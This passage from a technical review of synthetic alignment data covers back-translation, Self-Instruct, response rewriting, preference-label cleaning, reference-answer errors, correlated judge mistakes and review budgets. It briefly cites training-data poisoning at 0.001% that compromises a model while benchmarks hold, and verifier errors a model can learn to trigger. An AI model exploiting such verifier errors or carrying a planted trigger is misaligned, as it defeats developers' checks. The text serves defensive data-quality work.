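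The damage was mostly to instruction following, where the score fell from 31.2 to 10.9, and to writing, where it fell from 32.0 to 21.2. MMLU, a test of knowledge, barely changed. The effect depended on the model, as the same method slightly raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B, from 34.4 to 37.0.

### Rewriting the web text

Nguyen and colleagues added a step to improve the response, in a method they call back-and-forth translation. After guessing an instruction for each web text and rating the pair, they asked Llama-2-70B-chat to rewrite the text as a direct answer, copying where possible and trying not to add facts. They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama-2 and compared them with text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval.

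| Treatment of the web pairs | Win rate, 7B model | Win rate, 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated pairs only | 71.7% | 87.4% |
| All pairs, with responses rewritten | 73.4% | 90.5% |
| Top-rated pairs, with responses rewritten | 74.4% | 91.7% |

Rewriting the top-rated pairs added 2.7 points for the small model and 4.3 for the large one. Rewriting without selection also beat selection without rewriting. Only 13.6% of the pairs had the top rating, so rewriting makes many more pairs usable. A rewrite removes clutter, changes the style and makes the response fit the instruction all at once, so it's unclear which change matters most.

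The web text still helps. With the same 25,600 instructions, the 70B model won 90.2% of comparisons after training on rewritten web texts and 87.6% after training on answers that Llama-2-70B-chat wrote without seeing those texts. The rewritten responses were shorter, so the judge's known preference for long answers can't explain their advantage.

However, rewriting introduces machine errors into the response, which back-translation was meant to prevent. In one published example, a single sentence announcing that Apple had bought Shazam became a full press release, with invented quotations from both companies' chief executives. In another, the instruction asks why nobody rides the train in San Jose. The article reports low ridership and mentions lines extending to Mountain View, but the rewrite gives as a reason for the low ridership that the system mainly serves the downtown area. Win rates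 are unlikely to reveal such errors, because the judge sees neither the training data nor the article.

### Writing the prompt first

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, built the best-known pipeline that works in the usual order. Starting from 175 hand-written tasks, they had GPT-3, a pretrained model with no instruction training, write new instructions. It then wrote an input for each instruction, where one was needed, and finally an output. The result was about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples. One of the researchers checked an example from each of 200 instructions:

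| Check | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The instruction describes a valid task | 92% |
| The input suits the instruction | 79% |
| The output is a correct and acceptable response | 58% |
| All parts are valid | 54% |

One of the error rates near 50% that Das and colleagues cite comes from this audit. The errors increase at each step, probably because each part builds on the ones before it. They are most common in the output, which is the part the model learns to write.

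Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised the model's score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. Much of the gain may have come from learning what an answer looks like, because the untuned model had often repeated itself and failed to stop.

Wang and colleagues then replaced every output with one from a better model, leaving the instructions and inputs unchanged. In a human evaluation, the model trained on the new outputs did 10% better. Correcting the responses therefore helped even though about a fifth of the inputs were still unsuitable. However, part of the gain may come from the better model's style, and that model may also have handled some unsuitable inputs sensibly.

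For classification tasks, though, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 choose the label first and then write an input to match. When it wrote the inputs first, they tended to favour one label. Asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct ones.

Prompt quality still matters when a model answers the prompts. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat answer instructions from several datasets, then trained a smaller model on each set of answers. Instructions guessed from web text gave better results than those from *Self-Instruct*, but worse than the prompts of real ChatGPT users, even when the prompts were about equally long.

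Prompt-first pipelines also need a model that can write acceptable responses. *InstructLR* (2025), which generates instruction data for low-resource languages, warns that a model without basic ability in the language will produce hallucinated text. Starting from authentic text avoids this problem. In the Romansh experiments by Vamvas and colleagues, back-translation with authentic Romansh as the target was the better arrangement.

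### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent pipelines still guess instructions from web text, but some no longer use the text as the response. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), a model guesses an instruction from a web page, drafts an answer without the page, and corrects the draft using the page. For *EuroLLM-9B* (2025), a model wrote instructions from web documents in many languages. The directions given to the model required each instruction to make sense to someone who hadn't seen the document, which guards against prompts such as "Summarise the author's second point".

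Peng and colleagues added a check for mismatches. A model answers the guessed instruction without seeing the document, and the pipeline keeps the pair only if the answer agrees with the document. A second model call then writes the final response with the document available. The check raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 51.3 to 55.2, and the final step raised it to 57.8.

The 4-point gain doesn't isolate the harm from mismatches. About three fifths of it came from two tests of long texts. The responses at that stage also appear to have been the model's own answers, which would fit the instructions whether or not the documents did. The check may mainly have removed instructions that left out necessary details.

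Developers also use this approach to create tasks for agents, which are models that act through software. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a program chooses a website, a control on the page and the option to select, and a model only words the request. A checker rejects any wording that leaves out the option. Relying on a model-written prompt is much safer here, because the program has already set the correct outcome and can test the prompt against it.

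*QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents, generates each question from a tree of scoring criteria. When people checked 200 tasks from the final dataset, they found one question that did not match its criteria. They also compared 110 verdicts from the automatic graders with human judgements and found two errors. In both, the grader had accepted a wrong answer.

Drift is more common when a model has to infer what someone was trying to do. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark rather than a training set, builds tasks from recordings of people using a command line. In an audit of 150 tasks, 90.7% preserved the original purpose. Some of the others had lost the main goal and kept only a secondary step. The two audits aren't directly comparable, because the *QUEST* tasks had already passed automatic filters.

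### What existing text does not contain

Refusals are hard to obtain this way. Web pages rarely show an assistant declining a request, and a bare refusal contains little information about what was asked. If a page contains dangerous instructions, the reversed model will write a request that the page answers perfectly, and training on the pair will teach compliance. The rating scale Li and colleagues used marks down "controversial" answers but doesn't otherwise mention harm.

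When they tried 30 sensitive prompts, their final model usually responded cautiously or refused, although they hadn't deliberately included safety examples. Its answers tended to be safer with the tag from the human pairs, which suggests it learned some of this caution from those pairs and not from the web.

Li and colleagues took only the first exchange from each human conversation and wrote one instruction for each web passage, so their data also had no examples of an assistant asking what the user meant, correcting an earlier mistake or remembering a preference. The model failed at unusual formats too, such as drawing a cat in text characters or writing a sentence in which every word begins with Y.

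Some responses can't come from existing text because they describe a model that didn't exist when the text was written. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), built for a family of Polish models, has a category for questions about the model's identity, including its name, origin and authorship. A web page in which another assistant introduces itself would perfectly match the prompt "Who made you?" but would teach the new model the wrong answer.

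## Where a synthetic alignment pipeline should spend its checking

A developer who generates alignment data by machine usually has more of it than anyone can read. A typical pipeline generates prompts, samples responses from a model, labels pairs of responses, and then sets up rewards for reinforcement learning. The table lists faults to look for at each stage. "Tested" means researchers trained models to measure the effect, and "inference" means the advice extends such results to an untested case.

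| Stage | Fault | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Typos and clumsy wording | Leave them | Tested, on questions that still have an answer |
| Prompts | Vague or impossible requests, missing information | Repair or drop before generating responses | Partly tested |
| Responses | Wrong final answers after long reasoning | Usually leave them | Tested, mostly in mathematics |
| Responses | One fault shared by many responses | Find the whole group, then rewrite or drop it | Inference |
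| Preference labels | Labels that most of several judges dispute | Drop the pair | Tested |
| Rewards | Reference answers that match the model's own mistakes | Correct them | Harm tested, way of finding them inferred |

### Prompts: leave the spelling, check the request

Paying someone to correct typos gains little, since Alajrami and colleagues damaged every training instruction and their models performed almost as well. The choice of questions matters far more. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran over 1,000 experiments on building reasoning datasets. In one set, they took 31,600 examples from each of many question sources, had DeepSeek-R1 answer them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the answers. The average mathematics score was 58.8 with the best source of mathematics questions and 38.6 with a poor one. Using only the best one or two sources also worked better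 than mixing eight or sixteen.

Some prompts can't lead to a good response. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, benchmarked 13 ways of cleaning preference data and read 50 of the pairs that their best method had flagged. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Models tend to answer these with generic or invented text, so neither response is worth preferring. Developers who catch such prompts early also avoid generating and labelling responses to them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the recipe for a family of open models, removes or reduces requests for images and excessive greetings. Its developers report that this improved the model's behaviour, but they judged this by hand.

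Varying the wording of prompts takes little work and is probably harmless. It is safest to generate the response from the clean prompt and change the wording afterwards, so that a confusing prompt can't spoil the response. This advice is an inference from how Alajrami and colleagues built their data, since they didn't compare the two orders. Someone should still check a sample for edits that change the question, such as "Australia" becoming "Austria".

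Rewording can also produce preference labels. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier recipe that *Olmo 3* builds on, uses GPT-4o to relax one constraint in a prompt that has several. The response to the relaxed prompt becomes the rejected response to the original. For example, if the original asks for Australia's capital in one word, "The capital is Canberra" suits the relaxed prompt but fails the original. No judge has to compare the two responses, but someone should check that the rejected one breaks the constraint. Adding these pairs raised scores on IFEval, a test of exact instruction following.

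Filters on prompts make mistakes too. Developers usually remove training examples that overlap with test questions. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), another open model, this step removed under 1.5% of most SFT sources but 17.4% of one multilingual set, or about 60,000 examples. Its developers attribute most of those removals to false matches. Reading a few dozen of the removed examples is enough to notice so many errors.

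### Responses: answer filters have a weak record

Guha and colleagues tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers, and none gave a significant improvement. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that filtering lowered scores. A model trained on 1,000 reasoning traces scored 50.0 on AIME 2025, and one trained on only the 421 with correct answers scored 43.3. On a second competition set, the scores were 53.3 and 33.3. But the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and the AIME gap is two problems out of 30. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* offers a fairer comparison because it replaced wrong solutions with correct ones instead of removing them. The average score barely changed (43.7 before, 43.4 after).

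A correctness filter also changes which problems remain. In *Hint Tuning*, the filter classified each answer correctly but skewed the dataset by removing mostly long attempts at hard problems. The standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300.

Choosing problems by difficulty has worked better. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training models to fix software, dropped problems that every attempt had solved or every attempt had failed. The trained model resolved 57.8% of test issues, compared with 54.2% without the filter. The unfiltered version already used only successful attempts, so the filter must have helped by removing the problems that every attempt had solved.

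Published recipes still filter responses heavily. *ReThinker* (2026), a recipe for scientific reasoning, discards wrong final answers, failed tool calls, and reasoning that contradicts the answer. *Olmo 3* removes incomplete reasoning, heavy repetition, and responses that mention other model developers. Many responses can share this last fault, and a model trained on another company's outputs may learn to introduce itself under the wrong name. A text search finds these mentions with very little compute.

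Deliberately bad advice should still be removed from the data, even though answer filters have a weak record, because models can learn the style its examples share. Reviewers should therefore look first for faults that recur. If a developer knows of a recurring fault but can't remove it, an inoculation prompt can limit the damage.

### Preference labels: widen the gap, then drop what judges dispute

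The quality gap between two responses can matter more than the quality of either. *Olmo 3* trains its reasoning model on pairs in which the preferred response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the preferred responses alone lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. The developers don't filter the rejected responses, because mistakes in them can make the contrast more useful.

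Upgrading both the judge and the models that wrote the responses did not improve the average score of the version that answers without long reasoning (55.4, against 55.5 with older data). The developers suspect that the responses had all become too good to differ much. Adding weaker models raised the score to 56.3, and always rejecting the lowest-rated response raised it to 57.4.

Wide gaps also introduce a length bias, because stronger models write longer answers. In a fifth of the pairs, the preferred response was over 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. Checking labels one by one wouldn't reveal this bias, since each longer answer may be better. *Olmo 3* caps the difference at 100 tokens for chat data. The cap lowered some scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but the 7-billion-parameter model ended up better after reinforcement learning.

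Yeh and Li tested ways to handle suspect labels. They trained Llama3-8B with DPO on four datasets and scored its answers with a separate reward model. One of their methods flags a pair when GPT-4o ranks the rejected response higher, and another flags it when a majority of six public reward models do.

| Treatment of flagged pairs | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
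| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o flags, pair dropped | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o flags, label reversed | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Majority flags, pair dropped | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority flags, label reversed | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Dropping flagged pairs beat reversing their labels in every comparison, and when pairs were dropped, flagging them by majority vote always beat using a single judge. Dropping the pairs flagged by the majority also raised the score on all four datasets under rDPO, a loss that corrects for random label flips, so the two remedies don't fully overlap. However, the model that scored the results was also a reward model. It wasn't one of the six used for cleaning, but it may have some of the same biases.

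Reversing labels fails partly because a label can be unreliable without being flipped. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) lists several causes of unreliable human labels, including mistakes, matters of taste, annotators who apply different criteria, and pairs in which both responses are harmful. When both responses are harmful, reversing the label still trains the model to prefer a harmful one.

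Reversing labels did help in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which builds reward models from public preference pairs. Its developers kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. Adding pairs from the discarded pool with their labels reversed raised the best model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The developers selected pairs partly with a reward model trained only on human-verified labels, so their flags may have been more reliable.

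The value of reversing flagged labels depends heavily on how reliable the flags are. If 60% of the flagged labels are truly wrong, reversing them all leaves 40% wrong, and under the formula for random flips each is worth 4% of a clean label. If 90% are truly wrong, each reversed label is worth 64% of a clean one. Dropping flagged labels is the better default unless a developer has measured the flags' accuracy and found them nearly always right.

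### Rewards: the difficulty filter can keep the wrong answers

For programming problems, *Olmo 3* has models write a solution and a set of tests. It keeps a problem if the solution passes more than 80% of the tests, and deletes the tests that fail. This catches careless errors in either part, but not a misreading of the problem that affects both. This suggests it would be sensible for a different model to write the tests.

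The developers also have the starting model answer each prompt eight times and drop prompts that it gets right more than 62.5% of the time. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" six times and "Sydney" twice. With the right reference answer, the pass rate is 75% and the filter drops the question as too easy. If the reference answer is wrongly "Sydney", the pass rate is 25% and the question stays. As the model improves, such a filter removes more of the correct items and keeps those whose reference answer matches a mistake the model occasionally makes.

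A low-effort way to find these items is to list the prompts on which the model's most common answer disagrees with the reference, then have a person or a stronger model check them. This is also an inference, though Yang and colleagues used the same signal to replace reference answers during training. It won't find items where the reference matches the model's usual mistake, so finding those requires a source other than the model.

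Rising rewards during training don't show that the rewards are right. In *Olmo 3*, runs on a single subject reached higher training rewards than runs on a mix of subjects, but didn't do better on tests overall. *Olmo 3* also reports a control run with random rewards, in which the base model didn't improve on any benchmark. The developers used this control to check that test questions hadn't leaked into the training data, but it could also be used to check whether a gain depends on the rewards. Verifier errors that a model can learn to trigger need a separate search, because their initial frequency is a poor guide to the damage they can do.

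### How one model turns scattered mistakes into shared ones

If one model does all the work, it can repeat the same mistake at every stage, whereas fifty human annotators will make different mistakes. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia can write that in the responses, mark it as correct when judging them, and supply it as the reference answer, so each stage appears to confirm the others. *Olmo 3* has some of this overlap, because Qwen3 32B writes many of the preferred responses and later scores chat answers during reinforcement learning. Any pattern in Qwen3's responses that it also scores highly would be reinforced twice.

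Asking the same judge again helps only with mistakes that vary between attempts, such as those caused by the order of the two responses. A second model family should help more, though shared errors limit the gain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When used as judges, models overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

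*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found an even stronger overlap in errors. It compared a cheap classifier with language-model judges from three vendors on 5,003 items that people had rated. On the classifier's most confident errors, the other judges made the same mistake in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human ratings. Still, sending the classifier's uncertain cases to another judge improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight.

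To see how much harm this overlap does, suppose two judges each mislabel 20% of preference pairs and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree.

| Share of the first judge's mistakes that the second repeats | Wrong labels among the pairs kept |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 6% |
| 60% | 14% |
| 96% | 19.5% |

At the highest overlap, the second judge is almost useless. A majority vote of six reward models still worked well for Yeh and Li, who suggest one reason. When both responses are harmful, a single judge must still pick one and will keep the pair about half the time. Six models tend to split, so they are more likely to reject it. Several judges can therefore identify pairs with no good answer even if they often agree on other pairs.

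The choice between strong judges may matter little when labelling a whole dataset. *Tulu 3* compared DPO models trained on labels from five judges, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and the models' average scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3. The range could be narrow because the judges share errors or because the average test score isn't very sensitive to labels.

### An illustrative budget: 10,000 pairs and 2,000 checks

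Suppose a developer has generated 10,000 prompt–response pairs for SFT and can pay people to check 2,000. The numbers in this example are invented. Harmless typos appear in 1,000 prompts. Of the 500 answers to legal questions, 400 cite a court case that doesn't exist. Among the other 9,500 pairs, 500 responses contain unrelated factual errors and another 300 pairs are mismatched. That makes 1,200 harmful faults in total. Reviewers repair every fault they can see.

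The developer could check 2,000 whole pairs at random. Reading only the responses is quicker, so the same money covers 2,500 of them, but a reviewer who doesn't see the prompt can't tell when the response doesn't match it. A third option is to start with 400 random pairs, which should include about 16 invented court cases, enough to reveal the pattern. Reviewers then check the other 480 or so legal answers and spend the remaining 1,120 checks at random on the rest.

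| Plan | Mismatched pairs left | Factual errors left | Invented cases left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pairs at random | 240 | 400 | 320 | 960 |
| Responses only | 300 | 375 | 300 | 975 |
| Search for a pattern | 253 | 421 | 0 | 674 |

The third plan's advantage is larger than the totals show. After either of the other two, at least 60% of the legal answers still cite an invented case, so a model that learned the proportions in its data would usually invent one. The third plan leaves slightly more factual errors, but they share no pattern that a model could learn. If the legal answers had been fine, the search would have wasted 480 checks.

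An AI judge could first read all 10,000 pairs at low cost. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about six cents for one classifier's verdicts on their 5,003 items. Suppose the judge flags 70% of harmful faults and 10% of sound pairs. It then flags 1,720 pairs, including 840 of the 1,200 faults, and reviewers can check every flagged pair. If the judge shares the generator's blind spot and accepts every invented case, it flags only 1,440 pairs, including 560 faults. After reviewers repair those faults, 640 remain, and the share that are invented cases has risen from a third to 63%.

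That plan leaves 560 checks, and the developer should spend them on pairs the judge passed. The first 80 would turn up about four invented cases, and the rest would cover nearly all the remaining legal answers. This combination leaves about 240 faults, far fewer than any plan in the table does. It depends on reviewers checking pairs the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

Rare patterns are harder to find. If a fault affects 50 of the 10,000 pairs, 400 random checks have about a 60% chance of finding at least two examples. If it affects ten, the chance of finding even one is about a third. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) cites a study in which poisoning 0.001% of the training data was enough to compromise a model while its benchmark scores held up. No random sample of practical size would catch that, so a developer has to search for suspected triggers or control where the data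 comes from.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* automates part of such a search by testing a reward model on human-verified pairs. If the model gets a pair wrong, the method retrieves eight similar unverified pairs. If the model gets it right with probability p, the method retrieves 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is one pair when p is 0.9. Several language models then label the retrieved pairs, guided by similar examples that people have labelled. Over eight rounds, this directs the labelling towards the kinds of pair the reward model is weakest on.

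### A small trusted set

The 400 random checks can also serve as a trusted set for measuring noise, if the developer records the results and keeps those pairs out of training. If the true fault rate is 12%, 400 checks will usually give an estimate between about 9% and 15%. That is accurate enough to choose a cleaning method or, for preference labels, to set the flip rate in a corrected loss.

It is less useful for testing a judge, because it contains only about 48 faults. If the judge catches 70% of faults, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 83%. Planting 200 known faults would narrow that range to about 64% to 76%, though planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers, because a judge's errors depend on which model it is judging. A developer considering a second judge should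 also count how many of the first judge's mistakes it repeats, since its overall accuracy doesn't show this.

### More data or cleaner data

The formula for extra labels gives a rule of thumb for random flips in preference labels. A filter that cuts the flip rate from 20% to 10% is a net gain if it keeps more than 56% of the pairs. The rule doesn't apply to a bias that the labels share, because extra data only reinforces it.

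In a direct test in *Tulu 3*, cleaning wasn't worth the loss of data. The developers generated about 66,000 preference pairs whose prompts contained precise constraints, then used a program to check whether the preferred response met them. Only about 26,000 passed. Adding the verified pairs improved IFEval by one point but slightly lowered the overall average, so the final mix used the unverified ones. The preferred response in an unverified pair may break the constraint and still be better than the rejected one.

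The kind of extra data also matters. *Tulu 3* expanded one dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining responses to the same prompts, but the DPO model did no better on average. Increasing the number of distinct prompts did help. In SFT for reasoning, however, Guha and colleagues got large gains from sampling up to 16 answers to each question.

Adding preference data can stop helping or do harm, even when the data is clean. In *Olmo 3*, scores for conversation and logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more pairs didn't help or made scores worse, while a mathematics score was still rising. This makes the results from Yeh and Li harder to interpret. Every method that drops pairs also shrinks the dataset, and none of their 13 methods drops pairs at random, so a gain from filtering could come from the smaller size. They report that removing 20%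 to 30% of pairs works best, but in their tests of two methods on four datasets, that range gave the highest reward in only three of eight cases, and removing 10% was best in four. On UltraFeedback, one of the methods lowered the reward at every setting. A developer who tries a filter should therefore also train on a random subset of the same size.
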